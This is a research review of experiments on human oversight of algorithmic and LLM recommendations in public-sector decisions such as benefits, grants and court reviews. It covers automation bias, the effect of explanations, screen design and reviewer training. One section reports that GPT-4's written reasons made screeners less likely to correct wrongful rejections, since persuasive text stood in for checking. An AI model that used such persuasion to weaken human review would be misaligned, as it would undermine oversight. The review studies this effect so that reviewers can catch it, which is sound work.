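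The researchers think the cause is a lack of trust combined with an inability to judge the suggestions. Someone who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones will reject some of the right ones and accept some of the wrong ones, so the same person can both over-rely and under-rely on the advice. Inattention may also have contributed, since 37% of the participants failed a deliberately difficult attention check, although their scores did not differ significantly from the others'.

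On the 35 questions, caseworkers gave the right answer despite a wrong suggestion 18.5% of the time (*d* = 0.185), and a wrong answer despite a right suggestion 27.1% of the time (*f* = 0.271). Under the formula for the value of review, these rates mean that review improves on a tool only if the tool is right less than about 41% of the time. On the four easy questions, the limit is 67%. These estimates somewhat understate how well caseworkers notice wrong suggestions, because a person who notices one can still choose another wrong answer from the list.

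Based on the trial, a nonprofit that gives its caseworkers an excellent chatbot might see accuracy rise from 49% to 76%. But if an agency already uses such a chatbot on its own, adding a caseworker to check it might lower accuracy from nearly 100% to 76%. Laws on human oversight are mostly about this second arrangement.

Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct suggestions a much larger problem than wrong ones that people follow, and the rates in the table support this view. At those rates, if a chatbot answered 1,000 questions like these 35 and was right on 850, caseworkers would give about 230 wrong answers despite a correct suggestion. The 150 wrong suggestions would lead them to give about 29 wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. The researchers measured about this accuracy on their multiple-choice questions for a real chatbot then on trial with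 Los Angeles caseworkers. But those 29 clients would have received correct advice without the chatbot, so an agency might reasonably feel more responsible for each of them than for each of the other 230.

The trial's subject was close to real benefit decisions, but its conditions were less so. The clients were hypothetical, and the researchers asked participants not to use other tools such as Google. At work, a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could look up the rule or ask a colleague. The trial therefore measured whether people trust their memory of a rule enough to contradict a suggestion. Only 4% of participants said they were very familiar with the material, partly because nonprofit caseworkers have to cover many programmes.

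The caseworkers also do not decide who is eligible. The officials who do are better trained in SNAP and might catch more errors, but the questions came from mistakes such officials had made, so the questions would probably be hard for them too. Caseworkers did worse, with or without suggestions, on the few questions whose answer depended on a particular combination of the client's circumstances. Mrs Doran's application depended on such a question.

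### Advice from software and advice from people

The food-assistance trial did not test whether caseworkers would have followed a colleague's wrong suggestions as readily as automated ones. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that focused on this comparison.

Participants imagined that they sat on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. All read that the scores were 95% accurate. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.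 Participants followed the scores if they dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, which is the opposite of what automation bias would produce. In all three experiments, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

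The third experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this made the civil servants wary of algorithms. Their data fit that explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

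The experiments tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert with the same record, so they do not rule out that officials rely too much on software. Suppose officials accept 60% of wrong refusals, whether a program or a senior colleague proposes them. A comparison of the two sources would find no difference, but 60% of the applicants wrongly recommended for refusal would still lose their grants. Equal deference only means that replacing the software with a human adviser who made the same mistakes would not help. People may also follow software more often than a colleague and be right to do so, if the software is more accurate.

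The high rate of overrides also does not show that people are good at catching errors, because the task had no correct answer. If the score was 95% accurate, many participants may have been wrong to ignore it. The experiment also displayed the conflicting evidence in the same table as the score. It therefore showed how people weigh such evidence once they have seen it, whereas Mrs Doran's official first had to open an attachment to see it.

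The sample is a strength because it included civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. Their task was less like deciding benefits, since they made a single choice among three imaginary employees, while a benefits official checks one application after another against fixed rules.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or their own prior view, which is called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in their second experiment by changing one detail, the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. About half the participants saw the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and the others saw a typical Dutch name.

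Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and 8.6% did when it counted against a Dutch one. The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted its direction, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 4% of the time (one-sided *p* = 0.042). A test that allows for a gap in either direction gives about 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

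Most of the gap came from participants who believed consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. Among those who believed it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so people are not necessarily less selective about following algorithms than consultants, but the experiment offers little direct evidence that they follow algorithms selectively.

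The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5.0% of the time and against the Dutch teacher 8.3% of the time. The researchers again favour the scandal as the explanation, because it had made discrimination by algorithm front-page news. But they accept that civil servants on a panel with links to the government may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. It is hard to tell from a survey whether people's behaviour has changed lastingly or they are answering a sensitive question carefully.

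Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied discriminatory advice. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much borrowed money to return. They then trained software on the results to predict how well a person would do at each task. One version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left both out.

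The researchers then asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to consider twelve pairs of these applicants and choose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair software's grades, and a third saw the discriminatory software's. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The instructions also explained that relying on the discriminatory version might lead users to discriminate.

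This experiment tests distortion, since the fault lay in the weights and affected every pair. The researchers had told participants about the fault, but they still followed the discriminatory software as often as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software.

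The advice nevertheless changed who was chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair software, and professionals who used the discriminatory software favoured men. A supervisor who saw only how often staff departed from the advice might have thought they were overseeing the software effectively.

The researchers conclude that people followed the discriminatory advice more often when it matched their own preferences. Their figures also show that these preferences influenced choices about equally whether the professionals used the fair software, the discriminatory software or none. The professionals apparently already had these preferences, and the software did not change their strength.

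Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to benefits. Hiring and lending involve choosing the better of two people, while an applicant for a benefit usually has to meet fixed conditions. The professionals also earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the discriminatory software was more accurate (about 91% against 85%), so they had a financial reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An official whose manager tracks how many files they clear might feel similar pressure to follow a recommendation.

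### Large errors that nobody corrects

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. They had no documents to check, but saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. They could choose to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

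Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate as it was, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They were also more confident in the result when they could adjust the estimate. Being able to intervene thus made people more willing to use the software, which resembles Green's worry that oversight helps agencies adopt tools.

The interventions did not help. Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. Participants were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less. This happened with both human and model estimates.

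One possible reason is that the worst errors looked normal. A model makes its largest mistakes about unusual pupils, such as one from a poor family who did very well in the test. A low estimated rank would seem to fit that pupil's profile, and nothing else on the screen would have contradicted it. The participants had no information that the model lacked, and they received no feedback that could help them learn its weaknesses.

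The Swiss participants also stayed closer to the model's estimates than to the human estimates, even though the two sets were almost identical. This is automation bias in the comparative sense that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for and did not find. Both results can be right. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, while the Swiss participants had only their own guesses about pupils in another country. People may rely more on software when they have little other information.

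This experiment is the furthest of these from a benefit decision. The participants had no relevant training, and their predictions had no effect on any pupil. It does resemble work with risk scores in one respect, because an official who sees a score of 0.12 often cannot tell from the file whether it is too high.

### Checking recommendations against a case file

People did much better when they could compare the software's advice with documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on lawsuits by companies that buy old debts. If the debtor does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, a ruling for the company without a trial. Court staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case.

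That review misses many errors even without AI. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out judgment, 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed twelve real cases each. The files averaged about 55 pages, and students had to decide whether each file satisfied each legal requirement. Half the reviews came from students who also saw an LLM's recommendation, with quotations and links to the quoted pages.

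Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often per requirement than students without it, and took about a quarter less time. For example, students correctly judged the date of the last payment, which determines whether a debt is too old to claim, in 78% of cases without help and 88% with it. The assistant alone was right in 87%. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students scored slightly higher than the assistant alone. These differences were not statistically significant, but unlike the caseworkers, the students did not do worse than the assistant did by itself.

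Students who used the assistant also caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without the assistant had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues count this as over-reliance and say it affected few cases per requirement.

The number of defective cases was also small. Of the 18 reviews in which the company had asked for more than its original claim allowed, students without help noticed the problem in 11 and students with help in 17. Of the 19 with a defect in the debtor's address, students without help noticed it in 13 and students with help in 12. Six had a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, and each group missed half of these. The time limit may have slightly exaggerated the assistant's benefit, because the website marked any requirement still open after ten minutes as satisfied, which would have made slower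 students miss defects.

The results probably differ from those of the food-assistance trial in large part because the students could check the recommendations. A student who doubted a payment date could open the page and read it, while a caseworker who doubted a rule had to rely on memory. The errors were also visible in the file, whereas a payment that neither side had recorded could not have been found by reading it. The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed.

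Of these settings, this one is closest to benefit administration in its daily work. Staff compare a long file with a list of legal conditions under time pressure, and the person affected is often poor and rarely speaks up. Two differences matter. First, the students had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff, which made them stricter than the court. The court had not rejected any of 92 randomly sampled requests on the requirements the researchers examined, although six had serious defects. Second, wrongly marking a condition as satisfied in a debt case hurts the poorer party, whereas Mrs Doran was harmed because a condition was wrongly marked as failed.

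### From experiments to offices

These experiments have the advantage of random assignment. In the food-assistance trial, similar caseworkers answered the same questions with and without a wrong suggestion, so the researchers could attribute the lower accuracy to the suggestion. The result shows that knowing the rules does not ensure that a person will notice when the software gets them wrong.

The percentages do not carry over to an agency. In the food-assistance trial, up to 21 of 45 suggestions were wrong. An official whose software is wrong in one file out of fifty might stop looking for errors, or might learn the two or three mistakes it usually makes. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show which. Worledge and colleagues warn that weeks or months of use could produce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and they plan a year-long study with the court.

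People can also behave quite differently at work than in a survey. In the Dutch experiments, about nine in ten participants declined to follow the score. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an investigation which found that prison officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Neither figure measures how many of the overrides were right, but the gap is a reason not to assume that officials who reject a score in a survey would also do so at work.

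Agudo and colleagues suspected that the order of events was part of the explanation. Public agencies usually show officials the software's assessment first and then ask them to confirm or change it. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three invented crimes and judged whether the defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Some participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgment, and others saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessments first. Experiments that ask for people's own judgment first may therefore overstate how well people resist wrong advice when they see it first, as they usually do in public agencies.

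## Experiments on explanations and screen design

An agency could choose not to show the software's assessment first, and it could change what appears next to the recommendation. A field experiment with real funding applications suggests that adding a written reason makes officials less likely to notice a mistake. Written reasons are popular because of the opposite theory, that an official who reads why the software recommends refusing an application is more likely to notice a mistake.

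### Written reasons at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions that fund start-ups with a social purpose. Its staff screen out about half of the entries before outside judges see them. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment on this first screening in spring 2024. The researchers drew 48 applications at random from the 531 entries to a competition on fair access to healthcare. They recruited 72 experts from MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 community screeners, most of them business undergraduates. Together the participants made 3,002 decisions.

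Screeners passed or rejected each application on five criteria. MIT Solve regards three as objective: whether a prototype exists, whether the idea addresses the competition's question and whether it relies on technology. The other two are matters of opinion: whether the application is complete and intelligible and whether it deserves an outside judge's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a bare pass or fail from GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, or GPT-4's verdict with its written reasons. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without a recommendation involved some AI. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

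| | No recommendation | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4, all applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejection | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Agreed when it recommended a pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Passed the application | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Most of the effect came from the recommendation itself. Adding reasons increased the effect mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application on a subjective criterion. Screeners who saw no recommendation passed 76% of those applications. A recommendation without reasons lowered that share by 20 percentage points, and one with reasons lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application on an objective criterion, recommendations with and without reasons had about the same effect.

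Some of the rejections GPT-4 recommended were mistakes, at least by the standard of expert judges who rated the applications separately. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for these mistakes in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application that the judges rated highly, screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also saw its reasons overrode it 40% of the time. The written reasons thus halved the rate at which screeners corrected these errors, which in a benefit programme would be wrongful denials. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28 applications, and the judges rated only some of those highly.

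Lane, Boussioux and colleagues changed their headline findings as they revised *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). The early version emphasised that people with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application, and that advice with reasons raised agreement with rejections on matters of opinion by 12 points more than advice alone did. The 2025 version reports that people with advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, which seems to mean 19 percentage points, judging by the earlier figures. It also reports that both groups with advice screened better than people without it, and that reasons brought no improvement over advice alone.

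*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), in the trade publication iStart, quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not. The versions therefore differ on whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no recommendation, but in none of them did adding reasons to a recommendation improve decisions. Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that reasons work "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

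Experts followed the rejections about as readily as community screeners did. The one clear difference was that community screeners were swayed more when GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave reasons. The experts were people affiliated with MIT Solve, who would know the competition's standards but might know little about a particular medical device. Doctors seem to be harder to persuade in their own field. The digital health site DHInsights reports that clinicians diagnosing skin conditions were much more resistant than people without clinical knowledge to LLM explanations that contradicted their own judgement. A clinician can diagnose from the photograph, whereas a screener deciding whether a start-up deserves attention has little to check a confident explanation against.

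Fixed benefit conditions resemble the experiment's objective criteria, for which written reasons hardly changed how often screeners followed the advice. Many programmes also have conditions that need judgement, such as whether a household is in hardship or a repair is urgent. For these conditions, written reasons could well make officials less likely to correct a wrongful denial. The comparison is limited because screeners were choosing promising start-ups, none of which had a right to pass, while an applicant who meets the conditions of a benefit is usually entitled to it.

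### Why written reasons are not a record

An LLM produces both its verdict and its reasons one small piece of text at a time, picking each piece according to what is likely to follow the text so far. Lane and colleagues had GPT-4 write a step-by-step assessment, then a short explanation, and then a percentage for each criterion. They stress that the assessment is not a record of how the model reached its decision. The written steps influence the verdict because they are part of the text the model uses to generate it, but they may omit other influences. The same application can also receive a different verdict, with different reasons, on another run.

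The rule engine that refused Mrs Doran could provide a record of the exact comparison it made: income 27,400, limit 24,000, condition failed. It would make the same comparison if it ran the case again. An LLM asked to justify the refusal might write that the household's documented resources exceed the level at which the programme considers support necessary. This sounds more thoughtful but tells the official less, because it leaves out both figures.

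Even the accurate record would not have shown that the exception for changed households was missing. The official needs to see the full income rule next to the engine's comparison. She could then notice that the engine applied only half of the rule and, if the letter were also on the screen, apply the other half herself.

An older experiment on government decisions gives some support to this kind of display. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) compared people who made decisions on their own, with help from software based on written rules, or with help from machine learning. The software sometimes gave wrong suggestions, but both kinds helped people make more correct decisions. Explainable software combined with experience helped them detect wrong suggestions, although even experienced people missed some. Such experiments did not yet include LLMs that could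 write a persuasive case for either outcome, so the result supports displaying a rule more than displaying a paragraph of prose.

An explanation can also help if it exposes the weakness of a bad recommendation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment with 180 participants, some of whom saw a one-sentence explanation of each suggestion. Explanations of correct suggestions cited two or three supporting figures, while explanations of wrong ones cited figures that were ambiguous or contradicted the suggestion, so an attentive reader had a chance to notice the error. Explanations written by an LLM don't reliably expose errors this way, because the model can select only the facts that support its recommendation.

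Some people choose not to read explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to learn why the software rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. They skipped it most often when their bonus depended on repayment. An official with a target of forty files might skip explanations for a similar reason, particularly if reading them takes an extra click.

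### Judging before seeing the advice

In this design, the official records a provisional decision from the file alone, then sees the recommendation and can change her mind. One argument for it is Agudo and colleagues' finding that wrong assessments do more damage when people see them first. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), who similarly found that people adopt an algorithm's advice significantly more often if they receive it before forming their own view.

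Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made them well known. Its designs included delaying the advice and making people ask for it, and these reduced over-reliance compared with showing advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An agency that introduces such a screen will probably get complaints from staff and may be tempted to remove it.

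Several MIT Solve screeners nevertheless asked for this order in interviews after the experiment. Lane and colleagues thought it could reduce the AI's influence on matters of opinion but would take more time and mental effort.

Officials who judge a case before seeing the tool's recommendation may also reject more good advice. Suppose a tool is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and judging first makes the official overturn an additional 2% of the correct recommendations. That adds about 20 wrong decisions, as many as the tool would make on its own.

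Some designers withhold the recommendation altogether and have the software present evidence for and against each option, an approach known as evaluative AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an experiment in which this improved decisions without taking people longer, though its own test was less encouraging. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants judging house prices made more use of the evidence when no recommendation accompanied it, but in some cases many of them followed it to a wrong answer. An official who saw "income above limit" listed as evidence against Mrs Doran's application, and nothing in its favour, could make the same mistake even without a recommendation.

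### Giving a reason before accepting

Mrs Doran's agency requires a typed justification for overriding a recommendation but not for confirming one. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a rule that required people to justify accepting advice as well as rejecting it.

Students in a data science course at a US university each wrote a short research proposal, and an LLM then offered them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one proposed an irrelevant data source, one misinterpreted possible results, and one recommended an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

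Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only clicked. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for those who only clicked, a difference that could be due to chance. This is an unusually good result because having to write reasons made students better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

Without written reasons, the students rejected 35% of flawed suggestions and 19% of sound ones, so *d* = 0.35 and *f* = 0.19 in the formula for the value of review. At those rates, review improves on accepting everything only if the tool is right less than about 65% of the time. With written reasons, *d* rises to 0.59 and *f* falls to 0.14, and review helps if the tool is right less than about 81% of the time. A tool that is right 90% of the time would still do better without review, even if officials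 did as well as these students.

The students' written justifications were weaker than their decisions. The most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "it's reasonable". Other students cited the general principle that more evidence is always good, or repeated the benefits described in the LLM's output. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase. Most students who rejected the misinterpreted results did identify the faulty logic. The researchers can't say exactly why the requirement to write a justification worked. Having to write anything at all may have slowed students down enough to make them look at the suggestions.

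Writing reasons did slow the students down. Excluding those who accepted all eight suggestions, the median student took about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, writing one reason per file would add about 15 minutes a week for an official with forty files, though a reason that could stand up in an appeal would take longer to write.

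The students worked on their own proposals, in a single session, with advice that was wrong half the time. An official who writes "income above limit" for the two-hundredth time may stop thinking about it. An agency could check whether this happens by comparing how many errors officials catch in the first month and in the sixth.

### Confidence scores and warnings

A screen can display the software's confidence level, usually as a percentage. This percentage is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. Mrs Doran's risk score might match, but the percentages GPT-4 gave in the MIT Solve experiment don't. Lane and colleagues set the pass mark at 75% to match the share of applications the organisers wanted to screen out. They call this pass mark somewhat arbitrary and say the percentages result from how the model has learned to express certainty.

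Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model from case to case, but did not by themselves lead to better decisions. They suggest that improvement may also depend on whether people have information that the model lacks. A low score gives an official a reason to look harder, but she still has to find any problem herself. A high score could do harm in a file like Mrs Doran's. The rule engine would show "100% certain" because 27,400 is more than 24,000, and the official would have even less reason to open the letter.

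Warnings are easy to add, which may explain why they are so common. All the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw a note that "AI generated content can include mistakes", and those who only had to click still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. There was no group without the note, so we can't tell whether it prevented some acceptances. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, explicit instructions about discriminatory software did not make people follow it less often than the fair version. A banner that is the same on every file doesn't show an official which file to doubt. If it has any effect, it may lead her to reject more recommendations, including right ones.

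### Quotations and highlighted mismatches

A quotation with a link lets the official check a claim in seconds. Law students in Worledge and colleagues' experiment could do this, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the quotations.

The mere presence of a citation can also mislead. Some students in Tao and colleagues' experiment accepted the fabricated theory because it came with references, and one wrote that "extra evidence" is "always nice". An agency should therefore have ordinary software search the document for the quoted words and display only the quotations it finds. This check takes no staff time, but it doesn't reveal what the LLM left unquoted. For example, the line "applicant encloses a personal letter" could be accompanied by an accurate quotation of the letter's greeting and nothing from the rest of the letter.

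Highlighting draws attention to facts that don't fit together. For example, if the tax statement covers two people but the application form lists one resident, the screen could show both entries in colour. There is some evidence that people use such conflicts when they notice them. In *From Evidence to Decision*, participants sometimes overruled a house-price recommendation after comparing it with the facts about the house. One explained that "the house is very old which is overlooked by the model". Participants saw these facts without any highlighting.

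The case for highlighting eligibility data rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. But if the software highlights every difference in the spelling of a street name, officials will learn to ignore the highlights. The agency would need to record how often each type of highlight leads to a changed decision, and remove those that rarely do. Officials could also take a missing highlight to mean that the software has checked everything, when it has compared only the fields it was built to compare.

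### When evaluators can see who follows the software

An agency that logs overrides can show managers how often each official follows the software. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how this visibility affects people. He hired 450 freelance workers in the United States to sort images into categories. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist's assessment guided which 30% of them would receive an offer to repeat the job for double pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

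Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, nor did the workers get better at choosing when to switch. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate the workers would be in another session with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist also knew about their good track record made no difference.

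The workers feared that following the AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement, and the fear had some basis. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, they penalised three additional switches to the AI's recommendation slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on their partner's accuracy.

Money is not necessary for the effect. In his other experiment, Almog had 220 people do a similar task and then join a video call of a minute or two. Half of them knew that the caller would compare their use of AI with other people's. The comparison did not affect their pay. That half used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate.

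Image sorting is very different from benefit work, and in an agency the pressure may have the opposite effect. If colleagues see an override as careless or soft, an official whose overrides are visible may follow more bad advice. In either case, she would be responding to how the decision looks rather than to the file. Almog's private condition suggests letting managers see how often an official is right but not how often she agrees with the software. The agency would have to pay experts to recheck a sample of files.

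### A screen for the insulation grant

The table below shows how the energy agency could rebuild Mrs Doran's screen. The middle column shows which features experimenters have measured, always in other settings, and which rest on reasoning.

| Feature | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The tax statement and the letter are open next to the checklist | Partly measured: Worledge and colleagues' students checked advice well against linked documents | Reading time on every file |
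| The full income rule, including the exception, appears beside the engine's comparison | Partly measured: Janssen and colleagues tested explainable software, not this layout | Somebody must keep the text up to date |
| A highlight shows that the statement covers two people and the form lists one | Reasoning | False alarms |
| The official records which income figure applies before the recommendation appears | Measured: Agudo and colleagues; Buçinca and colleagues | Time, annoyance and some good advice rejected |
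| A one-sentence reason is compulsory for confirming as well as overriding | Measured: Tao and colleagues | At least 20 seconds or so per decision |
| No LLM-written argument for the refusal | Measured: Lane and colleagues, mainly for matters of opinion | The official loses a quick overview |
| The team leader sees accuracy on rechecked files instead of override rates | Measured: Almog | Experts must decide a sample again |
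| A third button, "ask the applicant", next to "grant" and "refuse" | Reasoning | Delay for the applicant |

The last button lets the official ask for a pension statement, which matters because the letter reports a death but may not give Mrs Doran's current income. With only the other two buttons, an official who spotted the problem would have to grant €6,000 without proof or refuse someone who probably qualifies.

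The experimenters tested these features separately, and an official who had to use all of them on every file might well find ways around them. The agency could first require them for refusals, where a mistake does the most harm, and use a simpler screen for clear approvals. Refusing would then take longer than granting, so officials might grant more doubtful applications, and whoever sets the budget would have to accept that.

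If Mrs Doran had not enclosed a letter, most of the new screen would not have helped her. The official could have read every document, recorded 27,400 as the right figure and written a sincere reason for refusing. Only the highlight might have stopped the official from refusing, and only if the form asked who lived in the house.

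## Experiments on training reviewers

An official who knew that tax statements often predate a death in the family might have phoned Mrs Doran even without a letter or a highlight on the screen. Training could teach her that, but agencies use the word "training" for four quite different things:

- general AI literacy, such as a morning on how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes;
- instruction in the programme's rules, including the exception for changed households;
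- instruction in one tool's weak points, for example that the rule engine never reads attached letters;
- practice with feedback, in which officials decide old files, some of them with wrong recommendations, and then learn which ones they got wrong.

The AI Act requires that oversight be assigned to trained people but doesn't specify which of these kinds of training they need. No published trial appears to have tested any of the four on officials who decide benefits or grants. The evidence comes mainly from students, doctors, tutors and military cadets, so it can suggest what an agency should try but not how much the training would help.

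### Practice with failures

The oldest evidence is about practice. Psychologists in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system sometimes broke down. Software raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The operator could check the software's advice by opening gauges on the screen.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed the work of 23 engineering students who used software to detect faults. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail and that they should cross-check it. About half also practised with software that missed two of ten faults, and heard after each 20-minute session how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the software worked properly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked it too, compared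 with 18% of those who had practised. When the software missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students without practice probably improved because they had by then experienced a failure themselves.

For the last fault, the software raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students accepted that diagnosis, about equally in both groups. Practice with missing alarms had not prepared students for a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, from 2006, in which students practised with wrong diagnoses. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults when there was no alarm. Similarly, an official who has practised on cases with misread incomes might check every income but still trust a summary that leaves out a death.

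In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) repeated the test with 88 students and told them all to always cross-check. The software gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had received the early wrong diagnosis also opened more of the relevant gauges (97% against 92%), and the difference lasted for the whole session.

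Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. An official at the end of a long afternoon could also open Mrs Doran's letter without properly taking it in.

Neither experiment measured how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the practice may have made this error more common without the researchers detecting it. The researchers also did not retest the students weeks later.

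### General AI literacy

The cheapest way to train reviewers is to give them a short text. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. The pupils then solved eight mathematics puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of these answers were wrong.

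| Text | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| AI literacy | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The difference in the middle column could easily be due to chance, but the one in the last column probably isn't (*p* = 0.025). The text made pupils more suspicious without clearly making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

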